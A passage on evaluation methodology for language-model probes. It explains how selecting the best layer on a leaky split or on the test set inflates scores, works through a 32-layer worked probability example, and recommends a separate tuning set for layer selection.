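Choosing the best layer adds another source of error, because a leaky split distorts comparisons between layers, as it did on NQ-Swap. Choosing the layer on the hard test set creates a different problem, because the best of many scores is partly luck. Suppose a model has 32 layers, the test set has nine independent groups, and each layer's probe has a 50% chance of getting each whole group right. If the layers' errors were independent, there would be a 47% chance that at least one layer got eight or more groups right. Real layers make similar errors, so the chance is lower, but the best score is still biased upwards.

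*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) found this practice in almost all published methods for one visual question-answering dataset, which had no official validation set. Answers that were common in its training data were rare in its test data, and many methods exploited that reversal. The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) suggests separate tuning and development sets as one safeguard. For a probe, this means choosing the layer on a third set of words or people that appears in neither the training nor the test data, even though this leaves fewer groups for training and testing.
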